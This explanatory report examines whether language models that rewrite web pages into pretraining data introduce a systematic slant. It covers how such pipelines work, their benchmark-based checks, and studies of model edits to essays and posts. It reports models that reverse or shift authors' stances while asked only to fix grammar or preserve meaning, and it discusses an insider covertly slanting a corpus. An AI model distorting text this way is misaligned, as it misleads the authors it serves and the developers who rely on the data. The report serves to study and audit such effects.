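# Systematic slant introduced when language models rewrite pretraining text

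## What rewriting a training corpus involves and what counts as slant

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one token at a time. A token is, on average, somewhat shorter than an English word. Developers first assemble a pretraining corpus, a very large body of text taken mostly from the web, and train the model to predict each next token in it. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts. Pretraining produces a base model, which holds a broad range of information but does not yet behave like an assistant. In post-training, developers turn the base model into an assistant by training it further on selected examples and rewarding the kinds of answer they want.

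For years, people wrote nearly all the text in pretraining corpora, and developers filtered and deduplicated it but otherwise left the wording alone. Many developers now have a language model, called the generator, rewrite web pages or write new instructional material, and they train new models on the output. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), on models from the American company Arcee, reports more than 8 trillion tokens of model-written text, about 6.5 trillion of them rephrased web pages. *K2-Horizon* (2026), which describes a family of openly released models, reports about 10 trillion model-written tokens in training runs that mostly totaled 22 trillion. A small but consistent slant in a generator's output could therefore affect much of the text a new model learns from, and a developer who judges the corpus by average test scores might not notice.

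### Why developers rewrite text

Good human text is running short. In June 2024, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that the usable stock of public human text was around 300 trillion tokens, and they expected developers to exhaust it between 2026 and 2032. *Kimi K2* (2025), the report on a large Chinese model, gave the limited supply of high-quality human data as the reason for getting more training value from each token, partly with synthetic text.

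Rewritten text also trains models faster. *Rephrasing the Web* (Maini, Seto and colleagues, 2024) reported that its method, WRAP, sped up training about threefold. *Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* (2025), from the data-curation company DatologyAI, reported that an 8-billion-parameter model trained on a mix that included the company's rewritten data needed 23 billion tokens to match the average benchmark score reached with 180 billion tokens of lightly curated web text.

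Part of the reason seems to be that rewriting repeats facts in varied wording. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which a model was trained on a fact 100 times in identical words and still often failed to answer questions that depended on it. When the researchers restated the same knowledge in varied forms, the model could retrieve it. Presumably, a model would also retrieve a distorted fact more easily if a generator repeated the distortion in many wordings.

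### Rephrasing and textbook-style generation

In rephrasing, the generator receives an existing document and an instruction to restate it, for example in the style of an encyclopedia or as questions and answers. In textbook-style generation, it receives only a topic or a short seed and writes the text itself, as with Microsoft's Phi corpora. DatologyAI calls this second method "generator-driven" and warns that the text inherits the generator's knowledge and biases.

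Anyone who has both texts can measure slant in a rephrased page by comparing it with its source. When a model writes a textbook chapter without a source, measuring slant requires an outside standard, such as what human authors write on the same topic.

Even with a source in hand, a rewrite can depart from it in several ways. The table takes an invented paragraph through four rewrites.

| Version | Text |
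|---|---|
| Source | The council closed Mill Street to cars in May. That summer its shops took about 4% less than the year before, and five cyclists had accidents there, down from nine. Some residents want the street reopened. |
| Faithful rewrite | Since May, by decision of the council, cars may not use Mill Street. Compared with the previous summer, shop takings fell about 4% and cycling accidents went from nine to five. Some residents would like cars to return. |
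| Changed framing | Cycling accidents on Mill Street fell by almost half, from nine to five, in the first summer after the council freed it from traffic in May. Shops took about 4% less than the year before, and some residents want cars back. |
| Changed fact | The council closed Mill Street to cars in May. That summer its shops took about 4% less than the year before, and cycling accidents fell from nine to five. Most residents want the street reopened. |
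| Changed attitude | In May the council rightly closed Mill Street to cars. Shops took about 4% less that summer than the year before, a small price for a drop in cycling accidents from nine to five. Some residents want the street reopened. |

The reframed version contains no false statement, but it opens with the accidents and describes the council as "freeing" the street. A fidelity check, which tests whether a single rewrite keeps the meaning of its source, could easily pass this version if it only compared facts. The changed fact results from replacing one word, "some", with "most".

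A real edit can even reverse a text's argument. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) includes a student essay arguing that perhaps America was not ready for self-driving cars, because "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons". Asked to correct the grammar, Claude Haiku wrote that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits" and that the country only had to wait until it could introduce the cars efficiently.

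### A definition of slant

One bad rewrite is an error. Slant is a property of the whole set. Let *x* stand for a source text, *y* for its rewrite, and *s* for a stance score, a number that places a text on some scale, for instance from −5 (strongly against closing streets to cars) to +5 (strongly in favour). Over *n* pairs of texts,

slant = (1/*n*) × Σ [*s*(*y*) − *s*(*x*)]

that is, the average change in score from source to rewrite. On this scale the reframed and the approving versions of the Mill Street paragraph would probably score above the source. The version with the false claim about residents would probably score below it. Errors that fall on both sides like this tend to cancel, and a shared tendency does not.

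Each change can be split into a part *μ* that all rewrites share and a random part with mean zero and standard deviation *σ*. The average of the random parts over *n* independent documents has a typical size of *σ*/√*n*. With *σ* = 1 and a million documents, that is 0.001. A shared shift of 0.02 is far too small for a reader to notice in any one text, but averaging doesn't shrink it, so it is twenty times the noise. With only a hundred documents, the noise would be 0.1, five times the shift. Reducing the noise to 0.01, half the shift, takes about 10,000 pairs of originals and rewrites, so reading a sample by hand is a poor way to look for slant of this size.

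The *K2-Horizon* team does not verify most of its synthetic text. It offers a common defence, arguing that the model learns from each token separately, so an error such as "2+2=5" is one wrong label and the tokens around it remain correct. This argument is reasonable for scattered mistakes in mathematics and code, but it does not cover a shared shift, where the slightly wrong labels all lean in the same direction.

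The closest published match to this definition comes from research on social media. In *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) asked language models to improve human-written posts on contested topics while preserving each post's voice and meaning. They scored each post from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour) before and after the rewrite, and estimated the average change for each topic. One of the models, Google's Gemma 3 12B, moved posts towards "in favour" on every topic except atheism, where it moved them towards "against".

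An average can also hide frequent changes that mostly cancel out. In *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025), most of the models changed the framing of about 15% of the texts they summarised. For news interviews, between 7.3% and 8.6% of summaries changed from neutral to negative, while at least 8.9% changed from negative to neutral.

A pull towards the middle is a subtler case. Tsirtsis and colleagues model it as *y* = *mx* + (1 − *m*)*ν*, where *x* and *y* now stand for the opinion scores themselves, *ν* is the opinion the AI system treats as neutral and *m* is the weight given to the author's opinion. The slant is then (1 − *m*) times the gap between *ν* and the average source. Take *m* = 0.9 and *ν* = 0.5. If half the sources score 0.2 and half 0.8, every text moves 0.03 towards the middle, but the shifts cancel and the slant is zero. If three quarters of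 them score 0.2, the same generator produces a slant of 0.015. So slant depends on the corpus as well as the generator, and a corpus can lose variety without slant.

The definition takes the source as its baseline, whether or not the source is fair or true. A rewrite that corrected a widespread prejudice would count as slanted, and whether that was a fault would be a separate judgment.

### Where a slant could come from

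The most ordinary source of slant is the rewriting model's own habits, which can shift a text without anyone intending it. *CLEAR* (2025), a study of how models rewrite arguments, cites earlier findings that model-written text tends to have a more positive tone than human text, and warns that this could turn an argument against something into an argument for it.

A developer can also choose a direction for the rewriting and disclose it. For *Teach reality, not ethics* (2026), researchers had a model rewrite 934 cases from scientific papers as prose meant to instil concern for the welfare of humans, the biosphere and AI systems. They published this aim, and each training document has a record linking it to its source paper, so even readers who dislike the aim can check the rewriting against the originals.

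An insider, meaning someone at an AI developer who can alter its data, prompts or training, could instead introduce slant covertly. The text might look just like the product of a habit or a policy, and colleagues and users would have no reason to investigate.

Output alone may not be enough to identify which of these origins caused a slant. Tsirtsis and colleagues also audited a feature on the social network X in which the model Grok explains posts. The context Grok produced agreed with pro-life posts more often than with pro-choice posts, and the researchers traced the difference to one guideline that X had given the model. They could do so because X had published how the feature works. If the guideline had been secret, the slant could have been mistakenly attributed to the model itself.

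Rewriting pipelines give an insider unusual reach because one generator can process all the documents under a handful of instructions. Millions of people write the web, so shifting its average would mean altering a great many pages. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, produced 486 billion tokens with a single generator of 1.7 billion parameters, and found that the choice of prompt affected the trained model's scores more than anything else they varied. *ReScraper* (2026) uses one model of 0.6 billion parameters to turn raw web pages into training text, and suggests that a small model, trained once, could keep preparing data for increasingly large models.

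A shift in one company's data could also reach models that other companies train. According to *Motif 3* (2026), about 70% of that model's 12.5-trillion-token corpus comes from a public NVIDIA collection that includes rewritten web text.

Some developers vary their prompts widely. *K2-Horizon* reports 66 billion possible combinations of concept and prompt attributes for its programming tasks alone. This widens the range of topics and formats, but a habit of the model that answers the prompts could still appear whatever the prompt.

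### The four conditions

For a slant to matter in a finished assistant, four things have to hold together.

1. The generator shifts text in a common direction. Tsirtsis and colleagues found this in short opinion posts. Abdulhai and colleagues found it in student essays, where people's own revisions were small and scattered while the models' revisions were larger and ran in a shared direction. Neither team studied a pretraining pipeline, where the prompts and much of the subject matter differ.

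2. The developer's checks miss the shift. Niklaus and colleagues define success as an average over 12 benchmarks of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics, none of which is a test of attitudes. Fidelity checks come closer to the problem but have weaknesses of their own. Kaliutau (2026), in *Same Change, Different Meaning*, planted small changes such as "exactly" for "roughly", and found that model judges approved them more often once another model had reworded the surrounding prose.

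3. Training passes the shift on to the new model. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (2025) reports a strong correlation between the political content of training data and the behaviour of the resulting models. A correlation of this kind leaves open whether the data caused the behaviour. Reading the documents may not settle the matter either, since work on subliminal learning suggests that a student model can pick up a teacher model's trait from text that does not express it.

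4. Post-training does not remove it. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, an essay from a research organisation, expects developers to have little trouble training away behaviours that are narrow and easy to notice, and much more trouble with broad attitudes. This is the essayist's judgement, offered with some hesitation, and no experiment in the essay measures the difference.

If any one of these fails, the assistant comes out much as it would have without the slant.

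### Reasons to expect little slant

Maini and colleagues designed rephrasing partly to avoid the biases of textbook-style generation. Their generator restates what many different people have written instead of supplying the knowledge itself, so they argue that the new corpus keeps the natural diversity of the web. This argument is reasonable, since a generator given a pacifist's essay and a general's memoir will normally return two texts that still disagree. Rephrasing does lose information, however, and the researchers capped each passage at 300 tokens because this often happened with longer ones. Diverse sources also do not rule out a small shift common to all the rewrites, since the essay and the memoir can both move by the same amount in the same direction and remain as far apart as before.

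Much of the synthetic text also leaves little room for a stance. *K2-Horizon*'s synthetic text includes reasoning for 250 million mathematics problems and 259 million programming tasks.

Developers usually mix the original web text back in with the rewritten text, which can dilute a slant. Maini and colleagues used equal parts of each so that their models would still cope with typos and untidy prose, and Niklaus and colleagues also used equal parts by default. If the original half carries no shift, a slant of 0.02 in the rewritten half becomes 0.01 across the corpus. Over a million documents, that shift is still more than ten times larger than the random error.

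## What published pipelines rewrite, instruct and check

Developers choose which web pages to use, how to instruct the generator and which of its outputs to keep. Whether to mix in raw text is one of the last decisions before training. Developers mostly judge these choices together, by the benchmark scores of a small model trained on the result.

### One page on its way into a corpus

Niklaus and colleagues publish samples from their pipeline, FinePhrase. One sample starts from a 2013 web page about Paul Revere Williams, a Black architect who designed houses for film stars in Los Angeles. Most rewritten pages are produced in a similar way.

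The page starts as raw HTML in Common Crawl, a public archive of the web. Software strips out menus and code, identifies the language and removes duplicates. A classifier, a model that only sorts texts, then scores the page for quality. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-CC Data Curation* documents a recipe in which several classifiers together sort pages into 20 quality levels. Niklaus and colleagues use a classifier that rates educational value from 0 to 5, with ratings derived from Meta's Llama 3 70B. A language model's ratings can therefore affect the corpus before any rewriting begins. Slant, as defined here, starts only with the rewriting, but a classifier that gave higher scores to one side of a dispute would add to the effect.

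FinePhrase uses four separate prompts, which tell the 1.7-billion-parameter model SmolLM2 to turn a page into a maths problem, a list of frequently asked questions (FAQ), a table or a tutorial. For the Williams page, the FAQ mentions that many of his houses stood in white neighbourhoods closed to people of colour, and the tutorial refers briefly to the racism he faced. The table lists famous clients but doesn't mention racism. The "maths problem" doesn't mention it either, and it contains no mathematics, only a question about who Williams was. All four texts stay on topic, but someone who read only the table would not learn that he faced discrimination.

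Some developers then filter the output. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a filter for midtraining, a later stage of training on more selective data. A verifier scores each candidate text, using published answers or derivations where they exist. Other checks include running code, having models judge the text and seeing whether several attempts at a solution agree. The system then accepts the text, sends it back for repair or drops it. This works well for tasks with a right answer, but there is no published reference answer for questions of emphasis, such as how much of an architect's biography should deal with racism.

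Finally, the developer mixes the surviving text with raw text and trains a small model on it as a trial, which can lead the developer to drop a whole category of rewrites. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a base model for Russian-speaking users that could correctly reproduce a statutory provision from its article number in only 6% of cases. To improve this, the developers collected legal codes, generated rewrites and ran controlled training experiments on each type of data. Question-and-answer text and the original legal sources helped most consistently. Rewrites generated by a script brought no consistent improvement, so the developers excluded them.

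### From the Phi textbooks to trillions of tokens

*Lessons from Scaling Synthetic Data for Trillion-scale Pretraining* traces the practice to TinyStories, a 2023 project in which researchers trained very small models from scratch on simple stories written by GPT-4. Microsoft's Phi team then trained models of under 2 billion parameters on a mixture of model-written text and raw web text, and these outperformed models up to ten times their size. Cosmopedia, a similar open corpus, contains more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories that Mixtral 8x7B wrote from prompts on a predefined set of topics.

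Large generators were expensive. WRAP, a 2024 method by Maini and colleagues, instead had a smaller model restate existing pages. DatologyAI later found that plain summaries of web pages could match Cosmopedia's benefit, which suggests that much of the gain came from denser text rather than the larger model's knowledge. Cosmopedia also did worse than every rephrasing method in the comparison by Niklaus and colleagues.

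NVIDIA rephrased text on a much larger scale for Nemotron-CC. According to NVIDIA's *Announcing Nemotron-CC*, the corpus has 6.3 trillion tokens, 1.9 trillion of them synthetic. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on one trillion tokens of its high-quality subset scored 5.6 points higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, than a model trained on DCLM, a widely used corpus of filtered web text.

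DatologyAI's own method, BeyondWeb, improved on Nemotron-CC's synthetic text by an average of 2.6 percentage points across 14 benchmarks at the same model size. The company then extended the method to build the data for Arcee's Trinity models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* describes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens, which include rephrased web text, about one trillion tokens of multilingual text made by similar means, and 800 billion tokens of code. The full mix for the largest model is 20 trillion tokens, so the synthetic share could be around 40%.

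DatologyAI lists Phi-4, Qwen-2.5, Kimi K2, Grok and GPT-5 as models whose developers have built on rephrasing or reported gains from it. The company sells data curation, so it benefits if rephrasing looks established, but the published token counts also suggest that it is.

### What developers tell the generator

| Pipeline | Generator | Instructions | Model-written share | Published checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
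| Nemotron-CC | Small language models | Questions and answers, condensed versions, Wikipedia-style paraphrases, passages and lists of facts | 1.9 of 6.3 trillion tokens | Quality scores for source pages; benchmarks |
| BeyondWeb | Several families and sizes compared | New formats, a more instructional tone, denser text | 40% in the published comparisons | 14 benchmarks |
| Trinity Large | Not named in the data section | As for BeyondWeb | Over 8 trillion tokens, for a mix of 20 trillion | Benchmarks |
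| FinePhrase | SmolLM2, 1.7 billion parameters | Maths problem, FAQ, table, tutorial | 50% by default | 12 benchmarks; audits of format, arithmetic, repetition and leaked test questions |
| Generative Curation | A language model, then three small models trained to imitate it | A written specification of useful training text | No published split between extracted and rewritten text | Prediction of text, in bits per byte |

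None of these checks measures stance or framing.

The prompts have a similar gap. None of the five from Nemotron-CC, which Niklaus and colleagues reprint, instructs the generator to keep the author's attitude, degree of confidence or emphasis. Some are strict about facts. The prompt for condensed versions allows only information from the original, and the prompt for extracted knowledge forbids adding or altering details. The latter also instructs the generator to ignore content without "useful facts or knowledge". Applied to a newspaper column, that would probably remove the argument and leave the statistics, and the result would favour whichever side had quoted more numbers.

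Other prompts give the generator more freedom. In REWIRE, a pipeline that produced 400 billion tokens with Llama 3.3 70B, the prompt presents the web page as an AI assistant's draft, which the generator improves in the role of an expert. With one BeyondWeb prompt, the generator continues a text in the same style. A continuation has no source sentences to compare it with, so in this respect it is closer to textbook-style generation than to rephrasing.

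FinePhrase's FAQ prompt lets the generator infer questions that readers might have. In another published sample, SmolLM2 turned a page about heart monitors for children into a ten-question FAQ. The FAQ includes the claims that all the monitors are user-friendly and that some insurance plans cover them. A reader with only the FAQ can't tell whether these claims came from the page or from SmolLM2.

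Varying the prompts may not solve the problem. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026), which describes a model for text and images, randomly draws a persona-style prompt for each rewrite, and one of the options is neutral. Different personas might slant texts in different directions, and these effects might cancel out, or the personas might all share the voice the generator uses for helpful people. Only comparing the rewrites with their sources could show which happens.

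Pipelines vary in how much they check the fidelity of rewritten text. Kimi K2's developers compare the meaning of each rephrased passage with its source before training, while the K2-Horizon team leaves most of its synthetic text unverified.

### A written specification instead of filters

*Generative Curation Yields Bigger and Better Data for Pretraining LLMs* (Liang, December 2026) proposed replacing the extraction software and quality filters with a language model. The developer describes useful training data in ordinary language, and the model uses this description to either turn a page's HTML into training text or discard the page. From the same pool of Common Crawl pages, the method produced 13.5 times as many tokens as DCLM and 1.3 times as many as Nemotron-CC.

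Running a large model over the whole web would cost too much, so the project trained three small models to imitate it. Together they agree with the large model on 94.6% of decisions to keep or discard a page. They produced Atlantic-CC, a corpus of 17.1 trillion tokens.

The abstract does not give the number of those tokens that were rewritten rather than only extracted. Rewriting probably plays a small part, because two of the three small models, FastText and BERT, are types that developers normally use to label text and are poorly suited to composing it. If the project uses them for labelling, most of Atlantic-CC consists of sentences that people wrote and models selected. Counting all 17.1 trillion of its tokens as rephrased text would be a mistake.

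Selection on this scale still deserves attention, because a single sentence in the specification applies to every page. The small models agree with the large one on 94.6% of pages and differ on about one in 18. These differences may be random or may fall mostly on one kind of page, and the agreement rate doesn't show which.

Some related systems also limit how much text a model changes. *DataOrchestra* (2026) splits documents into chunks of at most 1,024 tokens, then drops, cleans or leaves unchanged each chunk. It can't introduce slant into the text of chunks it leaves unchanged. *ReScraper* uses the outputs of three teacher models to train a small model to extract and clean pages, so any preference the teachers shared could reach the cleaned text.

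### What FinePhrase tested

The most informative public experiments on rephrasing come from Niklaus and colleagues, who published them in April 2026. They generated over a trillion tokens and changed one factor at a time. For each setting, they rephrased about 10.5 billion tokens, mixed them with the same amount of raw web text, and trained a 1.2-billion-parameter student model from scratch on the 21 billion tokens. They averaged each student's scores across 12 benchmarks. A student trained on DCLM alone averaged 13.77.

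The prompt made a large difference. With Google's Gemma 3 1B as the generator, Wikipedia-style paraphrases scored 13.14, slightly worse than DCLM, and passages of extracted knowledge scored only 11.81. Nemotron-CC's question-and-answer prompt scored 14.58, and the four FinePhrase formats ranged from 14.30 for tutorials to 15.31 for maths problems. Simple restatement, which stays closest to the source, therefore offered little benefit by this measure. The highest-scoring formats were those that reorganise a page most heavily, and reorganising a page requires the generator to select what to emphasise.

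The choice of generator also affected scores. The researchers compared generators from six model families, each with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters, and averaged the results over the four formats. Models trained on SmolLM2's rewrites scored 16.55, and those trained on Falcon 3's scored 15.54. Granite 3.1, Llama 3.2, Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 followed, with scores from 14.87 down to 14.49.

The generator's size mattered much less. The next table gives the average score and two individual benchmark scores for students trained on maths problems from Gemma 3 generators of five sizes.

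| Generator size | Average | SQuAD v2 (reading) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 270 million | 13.80 | 44.42 | 10.60 |
| 1 billion | 15.31 | 53.81 | 12.36 |
| 4 billion | 15.06 | 46.03 | 13.51 |
| 12 billion | 14.68 | 43.39 | 13.96 |
| 27 billion | 14.76 | 42.08 | 14.30 |

The average peaked with a generator of 1 billion parameters, and the researchers conclude that larger generators are usually not worth the extra compute. Results were similar for students of 6.2 billion parameters, which scored 16.85 with the 1-billion generator and 17.06 with the 12-billion one. REWIRE's elaborate prompt was a partial exception and did best with a 4-billion generator.

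The last column shows that the students improved on school mathematics with every increase in generator size. A developer who looked only at the average would choose the 1-billion model and miss this trend, because a high reading score outweighs it. The trend is visible in the full results because one of the 12 benchmarks tests mathematics. None of them measures attitudes, so a trend in attitudes would not appear even in the full results.

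These experiments are small by current standards, but the main result is too large to be noise. The researchers repeated the comparison between raw text and an even mix of raw text and FinePhrase tables in 72 runs, varying the random seeds and the student's size. The mix raised the average by 4.7 to 5.2 points, and the spread between seeds was at most about half a point.

### How much raw text the recipes need

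Training on rephrased text alone gave worse results than mixing it with raw text for all four formats. Adding raw text raised the score from 12.32 to 14.30 for tutorials, but only from 15.20 to 15.31 for maths problems. Most of the improvement came from benchmarks of everyday language and common sense, where raw web text does better than FAQs and tables. Niklaus and colleagues also cite the risk of model collapse, in which models trained only on other models' output degrade, as a reason to keep raw text in the mix.

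The required amount seems to be small. The researchers varied the rephrased share from 10% to 90%, using SmolLM2 as the generator. The average score rose from 15.1 at 10% to 16.4 at 50%, then stayed between 16.7 and 16.8 from 60% to 90%.

A larger rephrased share leaves less raw text to dilute any slant. A shift of 0.02 in the rephrased text becomes 0.01 in an even mix, but 0.018 in a mix that is nine-tenths rephrased. The benchmarks in this study slightly favour the less diluted mix, so they give a developer no reason to prefer the more diluted one. DatologyAI used 60% raw text in its comparisons and NVIDIA's corpus has about 70%, but the published accounts don't indicate that either chose its figure to guard against slant.

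### Higher scores from faultier text

Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 maths outputs from SmolLM2 and 1,000 from Qwen 3, both at 1.7 billion parameters. All of Qwen 3's outputs had a distinct problem and solution, as the prompt required, but only 68% of SmolLM2's had complete solutions. In a larger audit of 10,000 outputs per model, 23.0% of SmolLM2's contained no digits, compared with 0.1% of Qwen 3's. Of the equations in SmolLM2's outputs, 57.3% were correct, compared with 78.9% in Qwen 3's.

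Even so, SmolLM2's students did better, by 16.55 to 14.49. They were even marginally ahead on GSM8K, the mathematics benchmark, with 11.71 against 11.47.

The researchers attribute this to what they call template collapse, in which Qwen 3's outputs were so uniform that the student had less to learn from them. In the sample of 1,000, Qwen 3 began 115 outputs with identical text, while SmolLM2's most common opening appeared three times. Across their experiments, more rigid formatting correlated modestly with lower scores (−0.29).

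Variety probably explains only part of SmolLM2's lead. In the larger audit, Gemma 3 had almost as many distinct openings as SmolLM2 (1,857 against 1,897), but its students scored 14.72, barely better than Qwen 3's. The researchers offer another reason, which is that SmolLM2's developers had trained it on rewriting tasks. Over half of the lead in the average score comes from SQuAD v2, a reading test that makes up a twelfth of that average, where SmolLM2's students were more than 13 points ahead.

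Benchmark averages can miss bad content. A developer who chose among the six generators by average score would have picked SmolLM2, which had the worst arithmetic, with more than two in five of its equations wrong. If the average missed errors that a simple program can count, it seems unlikely to reveal that a generator describes trade unions slightly more coldly than its sources do.

This result does not show that errors are harmless. The two generators differed in many ways, so SmolLM2's errors may have harmed its students, with its other advantages outweighing the harm. Showing that errors do no damage would require two versions of the same data that differ only in whether the arithmetic is correct. The comparison is also inexact because the researchers counted errors in the maths format but averaged the students' scores over all four formats.

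The faults, which included missing solutions and wrong sums, are not known to have been slanted in any direction. The experiment therefore tests what the score can detect and provides no evidence that SmolLM2, or any other generator, shifts attitudes.

### What the checks measure

A benchmark average measures how often a student model gives the expected answers on a fixed set of tests. False content in the training corpus lowers the average if it contradicts those answers often enough. A change in how warmly the corpus describes nuclear power would not contradict any of them.

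Bits per byte, the measure in Liang's study, records how well a model predicts text it has not seen. It is the number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text using the model's predictions, and lower values are better. Suppose that once in every 1,000 bytes human authors choose evenly between two words, one slightly approving and one slightly critical, and that a slanted model expects the approving word 55% of the time. The average cost of this mistake is

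½ log₂(0.50/0.55) + ½ log₂(0.50/0.45) ≈ 0.007 bits

at each such choice, or about 0.000007 bits per byte. The improvements Liang reports for the small curating models are between 5.3% and 9.1%. If the starting value were one bit per byte, an improvement of 5% would be about 7,000 times larger than the effect of the slant.

In the recipes described above, quality classifiers mainly assess the source pages before the generator rewrites them. Audits for leaked test questions look for exact matches. Niklaus and colleagues searched for runs of ten words shared with their benchmarks and found them in 735 documents per billion tokens of rephrased text, compared with 841 in the source. This helps show that the student models had not simply memorised answers, but it does not measure framing.

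Agreement between models is another common test. For one set of Chinese-language puzzles, *Youtu-VL 2.0* took a vote among several strong models that had answered each question independently. The paper acknowledges that voting shows agreement, not sound reasoning, and says that people checked a sample. The problem would be worse with stance, because models with similar training may share a lean and outvote a model that doesn't.

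Fidelity checks compare a rewrite with its source, which is the comparison the definition of slant requires. In his study of planted changes, Kaliutau told the judging models to decide whether a rewrite preserved the meaning of its source, and not to test the source against outside knowledge. But the judge assesses each rewrite separately, and will rightly pass one whose shift is too small to notice. To detect slant, the developer would need to have the judge record which way each rewrite leans, however slightly, and then average the results.

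### Keeping the topics and losing the stance

Niklaus and colleagues answer worries of this kind in their ethics statement. They write that they do not filter for or against any topic, that the content distribution stays consistent with FineWeb, the web corpus they started from, and that every output rephrases an actual document. Working from actual documents rules out some problems. A generator left to choose its own subjects might write often about photosynthesis and never about local elections, but it has to cover local elections when it is given a page about them to rephrase.

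Topic and stance can vary independently, though. Let *p*ₖ be the share of documents on topic *k* and *μ*ₖ the average shift in stance on that topic. The slant of the whole set is then

slant = Σ *p*ₖ*μ*ₖ

Preserving the topic mix fixes each topic's share of the corpus, *p*ₖ, but does not limit the average shift in stance within a topic, *μ*ₖ. Suppose 2% of the documents concern immigration, and the generator shifts their stance by half a point on average without shifting the rest. The average slant across the corpus is only 0.01, but on immigration it is 0.5, and a user would notice it when asking about immigration. An audit of stance would therefore have to measure each topic separately.

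Even the claim about topics holds more securely for documents than for tokens, because outputs vary in length. SmolLM2's maths outputs, for example, ranged from 4 to 4,000 tokens. If half the source pages are about law and half about gardening, and the generator writes an average of 400 tokens per law page and 300 per gardening page, law makes up 57% of the tokens the student is trained on.

Later steps deliberately change the mix of documents. The open project Marin sorts its documents into 200 groups by topic and quality (Held, 2026, *Curating 25 Trillion Tokens for LLM Pretraining*). The team trained just over 1,000 small models on different mixtures and used their benchmark results to estimate how often to sample from each group. The AliceAI team enlarged its legal collection after finding that its web data had too much criminal and international law and too little of the practical law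 that users asked about.

Some researchers want to go further and build chosen properties into the text. In *Generative Curriculum Learning*, Maini (2026) rewrote mathematics problems for school grades 1 to 7. Models trained on them in grade order scored 3 to 6 percentage points higher on two mathematics benchmarks than models trained on the same problems in random order. Sukhbaatar, Weston and colleagues (2026) propose addressing safety, factuality and general quality during pretraining instead of leaving them to post-training. These aims are reasonable, but a developer who pursues them wants the new corpus to differ from the old one in some respects, so a difference between the two is no longer a sign that something has gone wrong.

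## Comparisons of texts before and after a model rewrites them

None of the published pipelines includes a comparison of stance between its rewrites and their sources, so the closest evidence comes from other kinds of writing. Researchers have compared student essays, social media posts and personal stories with versions edited by language models, and product reviews and news with model-written summaries. Several told the model to keep the author's meaning, so any shift that most outputs share probably comes from the model, not the task.

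### Student essays with human revisions as a control

People also change a text when they revise it, so a study of model edits needs human edits for comparison. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays for or against self-driving cars, which university students wrote in 2021, before the release of ChatGPT. Each student had revised a first draft after an expert commented on it. The researchers gave the same drafts and comments to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku and asked for five kinds of edit: a general revision, minimal corrections, grammar only, completion and expansion.

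The researchers compared the drafts and revisions using embeddings, long lists of numbers that a model assigns to texts so that similar texts get similar numbers. They reduced the embeddings to two dimensions and drew an arrow from each first draft to its revision. The arrows for the students' revisions were short and pointed in many directions, while those for the models' revisions were longer, roughly parallel, and ended in a region with no human essays. Completion and expansion moved the essays furthest, but even grammar edits moved them noticeably.

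Word counts show the same contrast. The table gives changes from the first draft for general revisions.

| Measure | Students | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in word frequencies (0 means identical) | About 0.2 to 0.3 | 0.48 on average for Claude Haiku; over 0.7 in many essays for GPT-5 mini |
| Pronouns | Typically under 5% either way | About 40% to 60% fewer |
| Adjectives | Typically under 5% either way | 57% to 90% more |
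| Positive words | Typically under 5% either way | 37% to 54% more |
| Negative words | Typically under 5% either way | 24% to 38% more |

Asking for minimal edits helped little. Pronouns still fell by 31% to 56%, and adjectives rose by 40% to 87%.

Abdulhai and colleagues interpret the shared direction as a move towards support for self-driving cars. One student listed four arguments for the cars and four against, then concluded that the benefits were greater. GPT-5 mini's general revision kept the four arguments in favour but reduced the four against to a remark that the technology was imperfect and needed regulation. The revised essay still supported the cars but was more one-sided.

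In Claude Haiku's grammar edit, the drawbacks no longer outweigh the benefits, but the sentence still concludes that America is not ready for self-driving cars, so the reason now contradicts the conclusion. This looks more like a mistake than an argument for the cars. One example cannot show whether such mistakes usually favour the same side.

The study doesn't score stance, and embeddings reflect style as well as opinion. The arrows would also run parallel if the models had put every essay into the same formal prose. All 86 essays are about one topic, so the plots can't separate the two explanations. The study therefore provides strong evidence of a common shift in style, but mainly examples to support a common shift in opinion.

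The paper's best-known figure comes from a separate experiment in which 100 people each wrote an essay on whether money leads to happiness, and 55 of them could use GPT-4o mini. Among those who had it generate much of their text, the share of neutral essays was 68.9% higher than in the control group. People who only asked it for information or advice wrote essays much like the control group's. Because participants chose how much to rely on the model, those who relied on it most may have had weaker opinions to begin with. The model also composed text for them, so the result is more relevant to textbook-style generation than to rephrasing.

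### Reversed opinions in short posts

Tsirtsis and colleagues did score stance, for nine models and 13 topics. The models either improved posts, as described earlier, or turned one-sentence arguments into posts. The researchers report the average shifts in stance and how often the rewritten version took the opposite side from the original. The table shows some of the results for two of the models.

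| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, for to against | Gemma 3 12B, against to for | GPT-5.6 Luna, for to against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against to for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 0.4% | 60.8% | 0.9% | 18.8% |
| Gun control | 0.2% | 31.6% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Nuclear energy | 0.5% | 27.3% | 1.6% | 10.8% |
| Death penalty | 21.8% | 0.3% | 11.2% | 1.6% |
| Atheism | 19.3% | 1.3% | 1.5% | 3.6% |
| Donald Trump | 7.9% | 7.7% | 2.7% | 3.6% |

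On most of these topics, nearly all the reversals went one way. The models moved arguments about the death penalty towards opposition, so a general tendency to make texts more approving does not explain the pattern. GPT-5.6 Luna, the only proprietary model in the study, reversed far fewer posts, but mostly in the same direction as Gemma. Larger models did not reliably reverse fewer posts. Llama 3.1 70B turned anti-feminist posts into feminist ones less often than the 8B version did (41.7% against 51.7%), while Qwen3 32B did so more often than Qwen3 8B (35.7% against 30.0%).

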